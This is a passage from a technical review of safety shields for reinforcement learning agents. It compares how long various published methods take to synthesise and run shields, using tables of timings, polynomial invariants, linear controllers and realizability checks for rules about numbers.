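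Updating a shield during training requires solving its model more than once. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the possible transitions are known and estimates their probabilities while the agent trains. By default, the program updates and solves the model every 1,000 episodes, beginning at the start of training, so a run of 10,000 episodes requires ten solutions.

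They also tried other intervals between updates. The table shows the results for two of the five environments. In Antlion, an ant has to walk around a predator to reach its goal, and in Gravity, the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well. The number of solutions is for a run of 10,000 episodes.

| Episodes between updates | Solutions | Antlion: reward | Antlion: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
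|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 40 | −10.74 | 9.7% | −2.32 | 0.0% |
| 500 | 20 | −10.46 | 11.0% | 2.95 | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5.27 | 4.5% | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| 1,500 | 7 | 6.17 | 3.7% | 11.02 | 3.5% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 6.06 | 4.0% | 12.92 | 8.2% |

More frequent updates made the final policy worse in Antlion, and safer but less rewarding in Gravity. A shield based on little data may confine the agent to the first route that looks acceptable. This would explain the poor results in Antlion, which a faster solver would not have prevented.

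Brorholt and colleagues say the updates are the most computationally demanding operations in their method, but don't report how long they take. Their largest model has only 2,000 states. With five actions, five successors per action and the default horizon of 100 steps, one solution takes about 5 million small calculations, or 0.05 seconds at the speed assumed earlier. The updates are demanding mainly in comparison with the learning algorithm, which changes one number in a table at each step. Starting the model checker and passing the model to it may well take longer than the calculation.

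A long horizon was worth the extra computation in some environments. In Crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one. The final policy was unsafe in 40.1 percent of episodes with horizons of up to 75 steps, but always safe with 100 steps or more. In Gravity, extending the horizon from 6 to 200 steps reduced the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1 to 1.5 percent, although the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. The calculation takes about 33 times as long with the longer horizon, which is still practical for a model of this size.

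| Study | Largest model | How often the program solves it | Reported solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2025 | Just over 100,000 states | Once | None |
| Heck and colleagues | About 87,000 states | Once for the minimum risks | Under 1 s |
| Pranger and Könighofer | Not reported | Once | None |
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2026 | 4,950 states | Once per learned model | None |
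| Galesloot and colleagues | About 118,000 states | Once per dataset | None |
| Brorholt and colleagues, 2026 | 2,000 states | Every 1,000 episodes by default | None |

None of these studies separates the time for building the model from the time for solving it. The short time Heck and colleagues report covers only the risk calculation.

### When solving does take too long

A shield that has to keep the total risk of a run below a threshold must calculate the lowest risk in each state and then decide which risky actions to allow. Two actions may each be acceptable alone but too dangerous together. With 50 such actions, there are 2^50 possible selections, or about 10^15. Heck and colleagues note that choosing the best selection according to an overall score, a problem studied in earlier work, is NP-hard.

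Their own method takes the agent's past choices one at a time and allows each one if the shield remains safe, rather than searching for the best selection. The result depends on the order, because allowing an unimportant risk early may leave no room for a useful one later. In most of their tests, about 40,000 of these steps brought the share of allowed choices close to its maximum.

Each step in building a shield that ignores the agent's history can require a new analysis of the whole model. If each of 40,000 steps took half a second, construction would take about five and a half hours, although the initial risk calculation took less than a second.

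Extending a shield that does use the history can take less computation, but both kinds take longer to consult than a classical shield. Before each decision, a shield that uses the history solves a small linear program to check whether the agent's choice is allowed. In a drone model with 1,859 states, Heck and colleagues measured about 700 decisions per second for a shield that also updates itself during the run, compared with 2,700 for a classical shield. At these rates, which include simulation time, a million decisions would take about 24 minutes instead of 6.

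The size of the model had little to do with this delay. In the drone model with 87,000 states, the same type of shield was slightly faster, at about 900 decisions per second, and added 99 MB of memory instead of 432 MB. The memory these shields use depends on how many different histories and choices they have stored.

Partial observability slows solving much more. The 401-state model that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu could not solve in 28 hours would fit into a few kilobytes, but the solver has to analyze the model's belief supports without listing them all.

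## Do methods that avoid enumerating states get further?

Some shields for continuous systems describe the safe states with a formula instead of a list of cells. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) argues that finite abstractions of complex systems are typically either too coarse to be useful or too large to analyse, and that automatic abstraction tools often take hours even for simple four-dimensional systems.

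The grid experiments described earlier support only part of this argument. Finer grids worked where coarse ones had failed, but those grids had only two or three dimensions. The argument is much stronger at the four dimensions that Zhu and colleagues mention.

### A simple program and its invariant

The alternative starts with a neural network that has already learned to control the system. A neural network is hard to analyse, so Zhu and colleagues fit a much simpler program to it. For a pendulum balanced upright, with angle η and angular velocity ω, the program is a single line that returns the control action

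−12.05η − 5.87ω.

A random search finds the two coefficients. It rewards programs that act like the network and heavily penalises those that reach an unsafe state.

The next step is to prove that the program is safe by finding an inductive invariant, a set of states that the system never leaves while the program controls it. The method describes this set with a polynomial E that must meet three conditions:

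- E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the program takes the system from s to s′.

If E starts at or below zero, it therefore stays there, and the system never reaches an unsafe state. The user sets the polynomial's maximum degree, and a solver searches for coefficients that meet the conditions.

In a small constructed example, a point on a line starts between −1 and 1 and must stay between −3 and 3. In each step, the program halves the point's distance from 0. The polynomial E(x) = x² − 4 meets all three conditions, and its invariant is the interval from −2 to 2. No polynomial of degree 1 would work, because a straight line cannot be positive in the unsafe regions on both sides and negative between them.

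At run time, the shield predicts where the network's action would lead. It allows the action if the next state lies inside the invariant and otherwise substitutes the program's action. For example, if the point is at 1.8 and the network's action would move it to 2.3, the shield moves it to 0.9 instead. The move to 2.3 would have been safe, because the program could have brought the point back. The polynomial x² − 8 also meets the conditions and would have allowed the move, but the conditions don't favour the larger invariant, so the method can produce a shield that blocks safe actions.

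One program and one invariant may not cover all the initial states. If the proof fails, the method picks an initial state and tries again with a smaller region around it, halving the region until a proof succeeds. It then picks an uncovered initial state and finds another program for it. The finished shield switches between the programs. Zhu and colleagues point out that the search may never end, because the regions can become arbitrarily small.

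Synthesis succeeded for all 15 systems tested, which had 2 to 18 variables, and took between 41 and 1,217 seconds on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. The number of variables did not reliably predict the time. A pendulum that had to stay within 23 degrees of upright took 1,107 seconds with only two variables, probably because it needed three programs. A platoon of eight cars, which has 16 variables but needed only one program, took 1,217 seconds.

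The shields prevented every violation in 1,000 simulated runs of each system. Most intervened rarely, but the shield for the 18-variable system, an oscillator with a filter, overrode the network 93,703 times in 5 million steps. About a quarter of these interventions were unnecessary.

The proof applies to a simplified model with time steps of 0.01 seconds and polynomial equations. It does not depend on the network, so the same shield would keep a different network safe in that model, though it might intervene more often. When the environment changes, engineers can keep the network and replace only the shield. New shields for four such changes took 239 to 581 seconds to synthesize, while training each network had taken at least 1,500 seconds.

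### The degree of the polynomial

A polynomial of degree d in n variables has

(n + d)! / (n! · d!)

coefficients, and the solver has to find all of them. This number takes over the role of the state count. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of the degree with a time limit of two hours. The coefficient counts in the table follow from the formula.

| Degree | Pendulum (2 variables): coefficients | Pendulum: time | Eight cars (16 variables): coefficients | Eight cars: time |
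|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | Over 2 h | 153 | 173 s |
| 4 | 15 | 23 s | 4,845 | 540 s |
| 8 | 45 | 24 s | 735,471 | Over 2 h |

Synthesis failed for the pendulum at degree 2 because the polynomials were too simple, not because there was too much to compute. For the cars, degree 2 was enough, and degree 8 produced far too many coefficients. The degree-4 shield intervened about 14 percent less often than the degree-2 shield but took three times as long to find.

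For a fixed degree, the number of coefficients grows much more slowly with dimension than the number of cells in a grid. At degree 4, going from 8 to 16 variables multiplies the number of coefficients by about 10, while a grid with 100 intervals per dimension would grow by a factor of 10^16. The method can therefore handle more dimensions if a low degree is enough, but nobody knows whether it is before trying.

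### Linear controllers in 896 dimensions

*Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiong and Jagannathan, 2021) reached far more dimensions by restricting the problem to linear systems, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus bounded noise. The method uses a standard formula from control theory, rather than imitating a neural network, to produce ten linear controllers that stabilise the system in slightly different ways. A search program chooses which controller to use in each block of 100 steps.

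A run of 1,000 steps has 10^10 possible schedules. The program calculates which states the system could reach under a schedule and discards schedules that cannot beat the best one so far. If 1,000 attempts produce no schedule that is certainly safe, it generates ten new controllers and starts again.

The largest tests combined several copies of a helicopter model into one system.

| Helicopters | Dimensions | Average time |
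|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 2.1 s |
| 4 | 112 | 8.3 s |
| 8 | 224 | 70 s |
| 16 | 448 | 458 s |
| 32 | 896 | 2,963 s |
| 64 | 1,792 | Over 1 h |

From 112 dimensions upwards, each doubling of the number of dimensions multiplied the time by about seven. Multiplying two square matrices takes eight times as much work when their width doubles, which is close to this increase, so matrix arithmetic is a plausible limit. At the same rate of growth, 64 helicopters would take about six hours.

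The 896 dimensions may exaggerate the difficulty. Xiong and Jagannathan give each copy a different random offset but do not describe any interaction between the copies. If the copies do not interact, 32 separate single-helicopter calculations would take just over a minute. The 28 dimensions of a single helicopter may be a better measure of the difficulty, though that is still far too many for any grid.

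Xiong and Jagannathan ran the tool of Zhu and colleagues on 20 of their systems, and it found no verified controller within an hour for 13 of them. In the largest systems, the learning algorithm became an obstacle before the shield did. They left the systems with 16 and 32 helicopters out of their training experiments because reinforcement learning has difficulty finding a reasonable controller for such large models within an hour.

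The gain in dimensions comes with a limited guarantee, which covers only 500 or 1,000 steps unless the program happens to find that the set of reachable states has stopped growing. A nonlinear system also has to be approximated by a linear one, with the error counted as noise, and the proofs work only when the noise is small (0.002 per step for the helicopters).

The same small margin limits what the network may do. Outside the initial region, the shield accepts the network's action only if the linear controller, with the tolerated noise, could have led to the same next state. For a helicopter, the network's next state can differ from the controller's by at most 0.002 in each dimension. Even so, the shielded networks earned more reward than the linear controllers alone on every system in the training experiments.

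### Comparing actions instead of states

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2024) removes the polynomial. Its tool, Aegis, compares the network's action with a linear program's, and uses the program's action instead if the two differ by more than a threshold λ. For one pendulum, λ is about 0.22.

Aegis first estimates a linear model of the system by making small changes to the state and action and observing the results. It then computes the set of starting states from which the linear program never reaches an unsafe state in that model. If this set omits any intended starting state, Aegis adjusts the program and tries again. Finally, it runs simulations to look for a value of λ that prevents violations with as few unnecessary interventions as possible.

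On eight systems with 2 to 7 inputs, synthesis took 112 seconds on average, compared with 337 for the method of Zhu and colleagues. The shields intervened 313 times on average, while those from Zhu and colleagues' method intervened 473 times. Neither method allowed a violation in 1,000 runs of each system.

These results show an improvement in speed and permissiveness, but not in the number of dimensions. Shi and colleagues use "scalability" to refer to the size of the neural network. Synthesis time stayed fairly stable for networks of up to 7 million neurons, while the older method slowed down considerably. Neither experiment shows whether Aegis could handle a system with 16 variables. In theory, calculating the safe starting states may fail to finish, though this never happened in the tests.

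The guarantee is weaker too. The proof covers the linear program in the estimated model, but not the combination of program and network. The shield allows any action that differs from the program's by less than λ without checking where it leads, and many such differences could add up. When Shi and colleagues replaced the tuned threshold with a random one, an average of 117 in 1,000 runs became unsafe, compared with 79 for the networks without a shield.

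Safety therefore depends on a threshold based on simulations. With no violations in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent (at 95 percent confidence). The threshold is also specific to one trained network, so a different network would require new simulations.

### Rules about numbers

Another approach leaves the numbers in the specification. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, use an extension of linear temporal logic that allows comparisons such as "y > 9". In their example, the environment picks a whole number x, the agent answers with a whole number y, and there are two rules:

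- If x < 10, then y must be greater than 9 at the next step.
- If x ≥ 10, then y must not be greater than x.

Boolean abstraction replaces each comparison with a yes-or-no variable and adds a formula that records which combinations of answers are possible. This reduces the infinitely many values of x to three classes: 8 or less, 9, and 10 or more. An ordinary synthesis program can then solve the game, and a solver turns its yes-or-no answers back into numbers. If x was 5 and is now 10, and the agent proposes 11, the shield changes 11 to 10, the only number that satisfies both rules.

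The difficulty now depends on the number of comparisons, not the number of possible values. With n comparisons, there are 2^n combinations of answers. Each class of the environment corresponds to a set of these combinations, so in the worst case there could be 2^(2^n) candidate classes. To test a candidate, the solver has to decide whether there is an x for which every combination in the set is produced by some y, and no y produces any other combination. Statements about whether some or all values meet a condition are called quantified formulas, and the time needed to solve them limits this approach.

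In practice, this step can be quick. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) applied Boolean abstraction to industrial specifications with 2 to 36 comparisons. The abstraction took 2.9 to 7.4 seconds, even though 36 comparisons have about 69 billion combinations of true and false.

*Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same logic for a robot that has to reach a target without a map, measuring its distance to obstacles with a laser. When the robot's chosen speed or turning rate would break a rule, the shield picks the closest values that obey all the rules. Without a shield, the trained robot reached the target in 98.1 percent of runs and collided in 1.2 percent. The shield prevented collisions with little effect on the success rate. The paper also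 tests a version for several agents in a shared continuous space.

Before deployment, a program checks that the specification is realizable, meaning that in any situation some action satisfies every rule. This check may never finish if the rules can refer to earlier values without limit. Kim and colleagues ensure that it always finishes by requiring the current state and action to fully determine the relevant next values, so the rules cannot describe random movements of the robot.

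One of their rules reduces pointless circling by forbidding the robot to return to a region within a certain number of steps. To express this rule, they divide the space into a finite number of regions, which partly reintroduces the grid. But the rule concerns success more than safety, and the regions can be large.

Realizability also does not prove that the rules describe the danger correctly. In a simplified example from Kim and colleagues, an agent moves along a line and must not go below 0. Their rule forbids steps below −1 when the agent's position is less than 1. The rule is realizable, but it allows an agent at 0.5 to take a step of −0.8, which puts it at −0.3. A backward search on a grid would find this move from the model, but with this kind of shield, whoever writes the formulas has to work out the consequences.

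### Shielding only where the network may fail

Shields of this kind are quick to synthesise but slow to use. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) synthesised a shield in 2.69 seconds for Particle World, in which an agent moves through a two-dimensional space with obstacles. But the shield had to check 1,000 formulas at every step, which made decisions 31 to 40 times slower. For a robot navigating without a map, the shield made decisions 4 to 5 times slower.

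The shield changed at most 11 percent of the actions, so most of these checks had no effect. Corsi and colleagues therefore identify in advance where a particular network is safe and switch the shield off there. One program divides the network's possible inputs into regions and tests sample points in each. A second, Marabou, tries to prove that the network is safe in each region that passed. The shield stays on in the remaining regions, which can number around 60,000, so a third program merges neighbouring ones to make them faster to look up. The merged regions may include some safe inputs, which only makes the shield run more often than necessary.

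The next table gives the times for five networks trained on Particle World. The preparation ran on a cluster with 160 processors.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Dividing the inputs into regions | 239 to 485 s |
| Proving regions safe | 1.4 to 2.3 h |
| Merging the remaining regions | 12 to 249 s |
| Synthesising the shield | 2.69 s |

With this preparation, the shield was active 29 to 45 percent of the time, and decisions were 13 to 22 times slower than without a shield. In the navigation task, decisions were only 1.5 to 3.6 times slower, but Corsi and colleagues skipped the proofs there to save time, so the regions labelled safe are only probably safe.

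Here the main difficulty is the neural network rather than the environment. Proving a single property of a neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and finding all the safe regions is harder. Larger networks and more inputs can therefore make the preparation impractical even if the shield stays simple.

The result is valid for only one trained network. Each change to the network would require about two more hours of proofs, so this method can't be used while the agent is learning. The full shield does not have this restriction, because it checks actions independently of the network.

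The proofs found dangers that testing had missed. Corsi and colleagues trained more than 250 networks for each task and picked the five best. In Particle World, these five had no collisions in 100 trials each, but each would choose an unsafe action for some inputs.

### When no shield exists

Engineers can refine a grid that is too coarse, but when rules about numbers are unrealizable, they have to change the rules or the assumptions about the environment. It may be hard to tell which is causing the problem.

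Rodríguez and colleagues illustrate this with two rules for whole numbers. If x < 2, then y must be greater than 1 at the next step. If x ≥ 2, then y must be less than x. The environment can pick x = 1 and then x = 2. The agent then needs a whole number greater than 1 and less than 2, and none exists. With real numbers, the same rules are realizable, because the agent can always answer 1.5.

The method looks for short explanations like this one. It writes out the rules for k steps and uses a solver to check whether the environment has a sequence of moves that breaks them whatever the agent does. For k = 100, the solver took 8 to 14 seconds on each of the industrial specifications, after the Boolean abstraction.

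Often no such fixed sequence exists, because the environment has to react to the agent's moves. The solver must then decide whether the environment has a first move such that, whatever the agent answers, it has a second move, and so on. This is much harder, and took between 341 and 5,343 seconds with only 10 steps. With 20 steps, the solver answered for only 8 of the 16 specifications. The number of comparisons made little difference. With 10 steps, one specification with 2 comparisons took 452 seconds and one with 36 took 507.

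If an unrealizable specification needs a longer explanation than the solver can handle, the engineer learns nothing about the cause. A failed search also does not prove that a shield exists, because the environment might win a few steps beyond where the search stopped.

The explanations are useful when they are short. In one case, a drone flying in wind had to avoid dangerous areas, and its specification was unrealizable for two reasons. First, the wind could be so strong that it pushed the drone into an obstacle whatever the drone did. Second, the drone could recover from one gust and then be driven into a collision by a stronger one from the opposite direction. The engineers could add limits to the specification on the wind's strength and how quickly it can change direction. The resulting shield would guarantee safety only while the real wind stays within those limits.
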